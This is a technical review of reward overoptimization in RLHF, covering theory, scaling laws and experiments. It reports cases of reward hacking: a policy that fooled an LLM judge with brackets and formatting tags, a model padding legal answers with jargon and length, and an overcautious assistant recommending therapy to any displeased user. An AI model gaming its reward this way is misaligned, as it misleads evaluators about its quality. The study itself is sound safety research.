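*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. A developer who sees the true reward start to fall therefore knows that they have already passed the best setting. The theorem covers methods with a single setting that, when turned up, always shifts probability from lower-scoring to higher-scoring responses. These include tilting, best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, a method introduced in the paper that chooses the number of draws at random and comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution when proxy scores are evenly spread.

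According to the theorem, as λ decreases, the average true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The last can happen when mediocre flattery is common and excellent answers are rare but score even higher on the proxy. For example, suppose 90% of base responses have proxy and true rewards of 0, 9% have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of −1, and 1% have a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1. The average true reward falls from −0.08 to −0.14 as λ drops to 0.82, then climbs toward 1. A developer who tried only strong penalties would wrongly conclude that the proxy was useless.

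The theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for responses whose proxy scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, the average true reward changes direction twice, rising from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falling to 0.05 at n = 45, and then rising toward 1.

The conclusion does hold if the true reward, averaged over responses with the same proxy score, changes direction at most once as the score increases. Under tilting and best-of-n, the average true reward can't cross any given level more often than this curve does. The exploit example meets the condition, since its true reward goes from 0 to 1 to −1. Even then, the result applies only to individual prompts, because different prompts can peak at different λ, and an average of single-peaked curves can have several peaks.

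Khalaf and colleagues find that, at the peak for best-of-n, the true reward has zero covariance with the logarithm of the response's percentile rank by proxy score. This condition is much like the one for tilting. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, solves this equation using a sample of responses with known true rewards.

Because the two conditions differ, the peaks can have different heights. Wahi computes both curves exactly for a set of five outputs in which the proxy overrates the two rarest. The average true reward starts at 0.31 and peaks at 0.67 under tilting and 0.68 under best-of-n, both at a divergence of about 1.1 nats. The tilted distribution gives the most proxy reward for its divergence, but it need not give the most true reward when the proxy is wrong. When Wahi instead makes the proxy overrate the most common output, both methods lower the true reward from the start.

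### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a score t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then however high the target proxy reward and however small the KL budget, some model reaches the target within the budget.

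The proof constructs such a model:

1. Pick a high score t, and let q be the base probability of scoring above it.
2. Raise that probability to c/t for some constant c, keeping the relative probabilities of the responses above t, and likewise of those below it.
3. The boosted responses all score above t, so for large t they raise the average reward by about c or more.
4. The divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

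With an exponential tail, log(1/q) would equal t and the divergence would stay near c.

For a heavy-tailed example, let the probability of scoring above t be t^(−3) for t above 1. Raising the probability of a score above 10,000 from 10^(−12) to one in a thousand increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the base distribution of 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of a score above one million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

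If the true reward has light tails, it can hardly change at such small divergences. For a sub-Gaussian reward with σ = 1, it changes by at most 0.2 at 0.02 nats and 0.02 at 0.0003 nats. The proxy reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the true reward stays about the same as the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to improve the true reward catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

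The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalized objective has no maximum at any λ, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think that the proxy reward and the divergence would probably both keep growing, which could still raise the true reward. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL limit. Once the proxy reward is very large, a model can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up quality in its ordinary responses.

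They also prove a contrasting result, that the true reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero if the proxy error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true reward. This follows from the separation of the two tilts described earlier. The result also requires tails that fall faster than any exponential, since otherwise the optimum stops existing before λ reaches zero.

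Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast when they keep only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has much lighter tails, the average true reward returns to the base average, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error. The same happens with best-of-n as n grows. Independent error can therefore cause overoptimization in best-of-n, but not in the tilted distribution.

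### Testing the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts both looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify.

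Sampling gives little information about scores rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that writing it just 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. In the theorem, by contrast, a small divergence produces an enormous gain. But they searched only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and they measured the tails of the proxy reward, so they could only infer the tails of the error.

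If reward models have light tails, and light-tailed independent error does not lower the true reward, then the decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption probably fails, because responses with large errors also tend to be worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The exploit example supports the first explanation, because its rewards all lie between −1 and 2, so it has no heavy tail, yet its true reward still falls almost to −1. Clipping a proxy's scores to a fixed range rules out the infinite gains but does not prevent this ordinary kind of overoptimization.

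It is difficult to replace independence with a weaker assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard Gaussian and the proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward. The proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. Nearly all of the highest scores then go to responses in that range with large positive noise. As the threshold rises, the average true reward approaches a limit instead of growing without bound. They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because responses near the top of the noisy range need slightly less noise to pass the threshold. Either way, an unbiased proxy with light-tailed error doesn't guarantee unlimited improvement.

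### The penalty as protection against an opponent

A KL penalty can also be read as a defense against errors in the reward. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee prove that maximizing average reward minus λK is equivalent to a game against an imaginary opponent. The decision-maker picks a distribution π. The opponent sees it and subtracts an amount C(y) from the reward of each response, but must pay the average of exp(C/λ) over the base model's responses. The opponent's best choice is

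C(y) = λ log[π(y)/π0(y)] + a constant,

so it takes most from the responses whose probability has grown most. Apart from the constant, C(y) is the response's own KL penalty. If the decision-maker has also chosen optimally, the balance condition derived earlier therefore makes every response worth the same.

The same mathematics gives a guarantee about real errors. Applying the entropy inequality to the proxy error instead of the reward shows that the tilted model satisfies

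average true reward ≥ F(λ) − λ log Eπ0[exp(error/λ)],

where F(λ) is the proxy's free energy. In the exploit example at λ = 1, this guarantees an average true reward of 0.14, above the base model's 0.098, and the actual value is 0.22. The guarantee is strongest at about λ = 0.75, where it is 0.15. At λ = 0.5 it is 0.09 and no longer promises any improvement, although the true reward keeps rising until λ = 0.35. A developer who followed the guarantee would choose a penalty about twice as strong as the best one.

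This reading justifies a penalty based on the base model's probabilities if the reward is less trustworthy for rarer responses. The opponent can change the reward far more for responses that the base model almost never writes than for common ones. Reward models have a similar weakness, because their training data contains few examples of rare responses. But their errors don't adapt to the policy as the opponent's changes do. If the error is independent noise, for example, the penalty protects against adversarial changes that don't occur.

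The protection also has limits. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, extends the game to penalties other than KL divergence, each of which protects against a different class of changes to the reward. He stresses that the result could be arbitrarily bad for changes outside that class. For KL, heavy-tailed overestimates fall outside the class at every λ, because they make the average of exp(error/λ) infinite. The game also doesn't determine λ, which sets the opponent's penalty for changing rewards. To choose λ on these grounds, a developer would need to know how large the proxy's errors are on responses that the base model rarely writes.

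## Experiments with a known true reward: how it rises and falls with divergence

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can move from its base distribution before a proxy reward stops being useful, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The models they studied are now several generations old, but many later experiments copy their design.

### The gold-model experiment

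The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Gao and colleagues marked the response with the higher gold score as better in every pair. They set aside 10,000 of their 100,000 labeled pairs for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

They then optimized a model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty, so K kept growing during training. The researchers recorded both scores throughout, shifted them so that the base model averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

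One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top response of 100 was a passage about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top response of 30,000 was a wrong answer about potholes, yet its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model therefore also makes errors, and the experiment can't show what happens when a policy exploits them.

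### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each method. With d = √K and R for the gain in average gold score over the base model, the formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between methods and between proxies. A larger α means a steeper rise, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives the peaks:

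best-of-n: d* = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

reinforcement learning: d* = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd*.

The peak budget K* is the square of d*. The table works through one case for each law, with coefficients chosen only for illustration.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative α and β | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Peak budget K* (nats) | 6.25 (n ≈ 1,400) | 55 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
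| Share of that gain at half of K* | 91% | 95% |
| Share of that gain at twice K* | 83% | 92% |
| K* if β is 10% smaller (nats) | 7.7 | 106 |

Under the reinforcement-learning law, a 10% error in β roughly doubles or halves the estimate of K*, the divergence at which true reward peaks, so predicting K* precisely is nearly impossible. But the peak is broad, so a developer who stops at half or twice K* still gets more than 90% of the possible gain.

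Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The law accurately predicted the new gold scores. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning law is weaker, because they chose its form after seeing the full training curves and then checked that fits to the early part of each curve also predicted the rest. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

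### The same pattern with human judges

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already reported this rise and fall for summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models with a range of KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preference for them fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

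They also ran best-of-n with ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked after fewer draws and at a much lower level than with a learned reward model. This matches the gold-model experiments, where the true reward also peaked earlier and lower when the proxy was worse.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained dialogue models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Proxy reward rose roughly linearly with √K. To look for overoptimization without new human labels, they split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized against only one. The two reward models' scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model gave lower scores. This test can miss errors that both reward models share. Crowdworkers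 also compared snapshots of the dialogue model directly, and their ratings fell short of the reward model's predictions.

An earlier version of their dialogue model had been optimized too far on harmlessness prompts and not far enough on helpfulness prompts. It gave exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Its harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise. An average over all prompts would have hidden this difference, and no single penalty strength would have suited both kinds of prompt.

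### How the laws compare with theory

The initial rise agrees with theory, which predicts that the gain in true reward is proportional to √K when the true reward and the proxy's error are Gaussian and independent. Under those assumptions, α mainly measures how well the proxy ranks the base model's ordinary responses.

Bai and colleagues explain the straight line by expanding both quantities around the base model. For a small change in the policy, reward changes in proportion to the change and K in proportion to its square, so the change in reward is proportional to the square root of K. Surprisingly, the pattern persists at tens of nats, where the probabilities of whole responses have changed enormously. This may be because a response has hundreds of tokens, and the choice of each one may have changed only slightly.

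If the proxy is unrelated to quality from the start, the true reward should not rise at first. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, at a penalty strength of 0.02. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a developer tracking it alone would have missed a drop in accuracy from 50% to 7%. Accuracy fell mostly because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. The responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, leaving no room for the answer at the end.

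Independent Gaussian error reduces the gain but never makes the true reward fall, so it can't explain the later decline in gold scores. Gao and colleagues call this loss of gain regressional Goodhart and associate it with α. They attribute most of the decline, and therefore β, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length. This account fits the theoretical condition for a peak, zero covariance between true and proxy reward, because a relationship that holds for ordinary responses weakens and then reverses. But Gao and colleagues did not measure this covariance or test which response features caused the decline.

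The reinforcement-learning law conflicts with theory near the base model. Its slope with respect to d is α − β − β log d, which becomes infinite as d approaches zero, whereas the theoretical upper bound, σ√(2K), has a finite slope. With the illustrative coefficients, the law exceeds this bound only below about 0.0003 nats, so the conflict hardly matters in practice. Gao and colleagues knew of the problem and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope at zero finite, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. Both laws must also fail at very large divergences, because they predict that reward falls without limit, but a real model's reward can't fall below that of its worst possible response.

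### Why reinforcement learning uses more divergence

According to Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The identity used earlier to prove that the tilted distribution is optimal shows where the extra divergence goes. Take any trained model π and the tilted distribution πλ that has the same average proxy reward. Then

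KL(π‖π0) = KL(πλ‖π0) + KL(π‖πλ).

The first term on the right is the least divergence that could achieve this reward, and the second is the excess. If a model has moved 60 nats from the base distribution for a reward that needed only 6, it is 54 nats from the tilted distribution. Such an excess can build up from small changes in word choice that don't affect the reward. At 0.2 nats per token, they add 40 nats over a 200-token response.

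Best-of-n limits such drift because it changes a response's probability only according to the response's proxy rank, and even 60,000 draws produce a divergence of at most about 10 nats. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous model, so changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, K grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

The extra divergence does not necessarily make responses worse. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same proxy score instead of the same K, the gold scores were much closer, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A divergence that harms best-of-n may therefore be harmless for reinforcement learning, so a peak budget measured with one method can't be used for the other.

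### Does a KL penalty do more than early stopping?

In Gao and colleagues' runs with various KL penalties, the gold score depended only on K. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller K, but the gold score there matched that of an unpenalized run at the same K. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given K, as theory predicts for a model closer to the tilted distribution, but did not measurably raise the gold score.

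They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, which they had mostly left at their defaults. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the growth of K even in their runs without a KL penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training with and without a penalty under three kinds of reward. They used Qwen 2.5 models on two tasks, answering general instructions and solving grade-school math problems. For the instruction task, they tuned the penalty strength for each model size.

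| Source of the reward | Measure of success | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Wins against reference answers | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model | Wins against reference answers | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Language model as judge | Correct math answers | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | Correct math answers | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |
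| Program that checks answers | Correct math answers | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program that checks answers | Correct math answers | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The model that ended at 1.9% had started at 37.5%. The judge could see the correct answer, but the model still learned to fool it with extra brackets and formatting tags. Early stopping might have prevented much of this damage. The rows for learned reward models are a better test of the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped training early in those runs. The penalty still helped, so in these experiments it did more than limit training time. When a program computed the reward, the penalty didn't help one model and made the other worse.

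Ackermann and colleagues also studied periodic resets of the reference model, like those in DeepSeekMath's iterative GRPO. Because repeated tilts add up, the exact optimum after i resets at penalty strength λ is the same as the optimum without resets at λ/i. So if training reached its optimum, a weaker penalty would do just as well as resets. But in a summarization task with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, Pythia 1B had higher gold scores with resets than with any fixed penalty they tried. With resets, its summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% with a fixed penalty. The larger of the two Qwen models, though, did about equally well either way.

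They argue that long training between resets leads to flatter optima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the proxy reward, and that the proxy is more accurate there. They propose penalizing the size of the gradient directly, which beat the KL penalty in every row of the table. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead estimates which responses the reward model can score reliably. Its method avoided overoptimization at larger divergences than the ones where various KL penalties failed.

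These results show that models trained from the same base model on the same proxy can differ in true reward at the same divergence K, because they can have moved toward quite different responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that limiting K bounds the damage from a flawed proxy but doesn't correct the proxy.

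A penalty can also be too strong. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories and used a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to compare them by Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. As the penalty weight λ fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The weakest penalty did best, so the sweep doesn't show where the true reward would begin to fall.

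The divergences that Raychev and colleagues recorded are also hard to interpret. The highest rating corresponds to a K of only 0.89 nats, but a model that close to its base can beat it at most about 85% of the time, a lead of 300 rating points. The recorded values are therefore probably not divergences over whole responses. Raychev and colleagues note that the stored values were smoothed, and they do not fit a law to them.

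### Proxy size, data and policy size

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward peaked higher and at a greater divergence when the proxy was larger. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on proxy size, while β fell as proxies grew.

Larger proxies have continued to help in newer models. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter story writer with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning, the largest produced the highest gold rating, though it was much bigger than the writer. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

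More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a test loss of 0.693. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need much less data than smaller ones to pass the threshold. The researchers suspected that this might be specific to their setup, because it contradicted other results at OpenAI. Aouad and colleagues later studied how the amount of data and the KL budget jointly limit the true reward.

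A proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a less reliable guide. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss withstand optimization equally well. But in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, yet produced lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. One judge was also more useful partway through its own training, when its accuracy was 79%, than at the end, when it was 82%.

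The gold judge may have influenced that ranking, because it answered without reasoning and so may have favored stories selected by judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare stories from the two groups, it preferred those from the non-reasoning group in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive.

The size of the optimized model mattered less in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, which tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same K. Raychev and colleagues, who used reasoning judges, found that an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked after about 130 steps and a 4-billion-parameter one after about 320, while smaller writers peaked near the end of training. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the larger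 writers may have moved further per step.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO trains on preferences directly, so there is no separate proxy for the model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether DPO avoids overoptimization. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

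The win rate again rose and then fell as K increased. With weak penalties, models often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model's fell less, especially with IPO. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result for proxy size, because in these methods the same network is both the policy and an implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends with Gemma2-2b on dialogue data.

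The reinforcement-learning law also fit these win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in √K, the form of the best-of-n law, fit about equally well. The comparison therefore supports an initial rise proportional to √K, which a quadratic in K can't reproduce, but it doesn't favor the reinforcement-learning law's logarithm over the simpler quadratic in √K.

DPO often exaggerates a preference for length, so longer summaries might explain the decline in win rate at larger divergences. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction that discourages length and trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model again. The corrected model did better when they adjusted the win rates for length, but worse than the ordinary one at small divergences. Its win rate still declined at larger divergences, perhaps more sharply, so length was only one of the features that training exploited.

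They trace the problem to responses that don't appear in the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data compares only the first two, with each preferred once. If the base model gives those two equal probability, DPO's loss depends only on the odds between them. Any model that keeps them equally likely therefore fits the data perfectly, even if it nearly always gives the third. Real datasets leave out almost every possible response, so a model can fit them well and still favor bad responses.

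### Retraining the reward model

If proxies fail on responses unlike their training data, developers can collect new comparisons from the tuned model and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance d/k, that these distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), for a total of

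R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak moves to k times the original d*, where the gain is also k times as large. With the illustrative coefficients, four rounds would raise the maximum gain from 1.48 to 5.9, at a divergence of 870 nats.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxies 70 or 160 million. After the first round of proxy training, the gold score collapsed and became negative at divergences beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences, but some overoptimization remained, and the improvements began to level off after the third round.

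Training each new proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best, partly because later proxies had more data. The fourth had four times as many comparisons as the first. But proxies trained on only the latest comparisons, or on a fixed-size mixture from all rounds, also did much better than the first-round proxy, so responses from the tuned model were useful even without a larger dataset. Bai and colleagues had found the same with human labels. In a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on a mixture that included comparisons from later models.

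Wolf and colleagues' most reliable method reset the policy to its supervised starting point in each round, so it doesn't match Gao and colleagues' assumption that distances add across rounds. Continuing from the previous round's policy fits that assumption better but worked worst. Once a policy trained this way had overoptimized, it had too little variety left to recover, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

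## Experiments that test the theoretical predictions: the frontier and the amount of preference data

The overoptimization experiments compare trained models with one another, so they can't show how much reward a perfect optimizer would have gained at the same divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple estimated this limit for two tasks and measured how far common methods fall below it. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues studied a second limit, set by the amount of preference data used to train the proxy.

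### Estimating the frontier from scored samples

To apply the covariance formula for the gain, draw m responses to a prompt from the base model, score them, and give response i the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ).

The weights add up to 1 and approximate the tilted distribution using only the sampled responses. The estimates are then

gain = Σ wᵢrᵢ − (1/m) Σ rᵢ

K = (1/λ) Σ wᵢrᵢ − log[(1/m) Σ exp(rᵢ/λ)].

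Suppose four draws in the three-response example give A, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 1.44 the weights are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The weighted average reward is 1.25 and the plain average is 0.75, so the estimated gain is 0.5 and the estimated K is 0.173 nats. Both estimates are exact because this sample happens to have the same proportions as the base model. Draws of A, A, A and B would instead give an estimated gain of 0.15 and an estimated K of 0.05 nats. About a third of samples of four contain no C, so their estimates leave out the best response.

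If developers optimize one reward and measure another, the optimized reward sets the weights. Monteiro Paes and colleagues define the optimized reward as "gold" and the measured one as "proxy". Their covariance theorem also holds with the two roles swapped, and a developer worried about overoptimization needs that version, with the proxy in the weights and the gold reward in the averages.

### Why a weak penalty needs many samples

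With 10 or 100 samples per prompt, the estimated frontiers were too low and ended too early. The curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincided over most of the range, but they can't coincide beyond 6.9 nats (log 1,000), the highest K that 1,000 samples can show.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive the variance of the estimated gain for large m. For a Gaussian reward, their formula works out to

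σ²[(1 + 2K) exp(2K) − 1] / m.

A standard error of 0.1σ on one prompt therefore requires about 440 samples at 0.5 nats and 27,000 at 2 nats. Averaging over many prompts reduces this random error, so fewer samples per prompt can be enough. But small samples also tend to miss rare high-reward responses, which biases the estimate downward on every prompt, and averaging does not remove this bias.

This bias is hard to detect from the samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that reweighted estimates can fail without visible signs when the number of samples is far below e^K. In their example, the true share of the tuned model's responses with a log-ratio well below K may be close to zero, but the estimate is almost always exactly 100%, because every response in the sample has such a log-ratio. They also warn against judging convergence by the variance within the sample. The confidence bands around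 the Apple frontiers come from resampling the data, so they can't show the effect of responses that were never drawn.

The estimated frontier for the safety task ends at 9.14 nats, just below log 10,000 ≈ 9.21. The difference of 0.07 nats is the entropy of the weights, so the weights there are spread over only e^0.07 ≈ 1.07 effective responses per prompt. The endpoint is therefore little more than the highest score among 10,000 samples. For a Gaussian reward, that score averages 3.85σ above the mean, while the true frontier at 9.14 nats is 4.28σ above it. The summarization frontier ends at 7.96 nats, where the weights are spread over about 3.5 effective responses.

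### How close four methods came

For summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used Reddit posts and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already trained on human-written summaries. A second 1-billion-parameter model, trained on human preferences, supplied the reward. For safety, they used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers. The safety reward model also had 7 billion parameters and was trained on comparisons of how safe responses were. They traced each frontier by varying λ from 0.01 to 10.

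The experiments compared these frontiers with best-of-n for n up to 10,000 and with models trained by PPO, GRPO and DPO, using more than a dozen settings for each training method on each task. The table shows the highest gain in reward within each frontier's range of K, and that gain as a share of the estimated limit.

| Method | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
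| Best-of-n | 2.72 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.12 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.08 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |
| DPO | 1.69 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

These percentages don't compare models at equal K, because a method's gain can peak before the end of the range. But the full curves show that at every divergence tested, PPO and GRPO were well below the frontier and best-of-n was close to it.

Some of the agreement for best-of-n is built into the method. Near the right end of the curve, the estimated frontier is roughly the best score among 10,000 samples, which is exactly what best-of-10,000 selects. The agreement at smaller divergences is better evidence. If rewards had an exponential upper tail, best-of-16 would fall visibly short, reaching only about 73% of the possible gain, so the rewards in these two tasks probably have fairly short upper tails. Yang and colleagues and *The Asymptotics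 of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proved that best-of-n approaches the optimum for very long responses, but Reddit summaries are short, so those theorems alone would not have predicted such a close match.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the divergence of best-of-n with the estimator from Beirami and colleagues. The choice of estimator matters most for safety prompts, where a model may often give the same short refusal and the usual formula would overstate K.

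The paper's exact formula for the gain, λ(K + K′), rules out the older √K scaling as a universal law, but that scaling still holds exactly for a Gaussian reward. The paper's claim that the formula disproves √K scaling is therefore too strong.

All of these comparisons used the same reward for optimization and scoring. The results therefore show how efficiently each method raises that reward, but not whether the responses improved. A best-of-10,000 response is close to the frontier for the proxy reward but may still be well past the peak of the true reward.

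### What could explain the gap

Some of a trained model's divergence has no effect on its reward, and the Apple frontier can be used to estimate how much. If the frontier followed σ√(2K), a model with 77% of the possible gain at its divergence could have reached the same reward with 59% of that divergence.

Poor tuning could explain some of PPO's gap. Depending on the settings, its highest gain ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 on the safety task and from 0.01 to 0.21 on summarization. GRPO was much less sensitive to its settings on the safety task, where all 13 runs reached between 1.89 and 2.12. Trying more settings of the same kind would probably not bring GRPO to 2.76.

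Chance differences between training runs are a less likely cause. Across five seeds, the area under the reward–KL curve on the safety task varied only from 3.8 to 4.2 for GRPO and from 4.8 to 5.1 for PPO. PPO did better than GRPO by this measure, although GRPO had the higher maximum. The areas for summarization are harder to interpret because, if they cover the same 7.96 nats, most of the PPO areas imply an average gain of nearly 0.3, which is more than the highest gain listed for any PPO run.

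GRPO's small groups make its training signal noisy, but larger groups hardly helped. On the safety task, increasing the group from 16 to 64 responses with otherwise identical settings raised the highest gain from 2.07 to 2.08. On summarization, the highest gain fell from 0.276 to 0.273 when the group grew from 8 to 16.

Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, it tends to use about the same divergence on every prompt, while the optimum uses more where rewards vary more. If rewards are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, dividing the divergence equally loses 14% of the possible gain. But best-of-n with a fixed n also gives every prompt about the same divergence, and it stayed near the frontier, so the loss from an equal division was probably small in these tasks.

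*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) identifies another possible cause, which is that many training programs compute the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly. They have to estimate the penalty from sampled tokens. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as PPO usually does, gives the correct gradient on average, while adding an estimate to the loss, as GRPO does, gives a biased one. GRPO's usual estimate for a token is

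ρ − 1 − log ρ,

where ρ is the token's base probability divided by its current probability. The average of this estimate is the correct KL divergence. Its average gradient, however, is the gradient of the reversed divergence.

In the three-response example, the best model under a reversed penalty needs 0.177 nats to reach an average reward of 1.25, compared with 0.173 for the tilted distribution. With pass/fail rewards there is no loss, because both optima keep correct responses in their original proportions. Reversing the penalty therefore seems to have too small an effect to explain the gap on its own, at least in simple cases. It also can't explain why PPO falls short.

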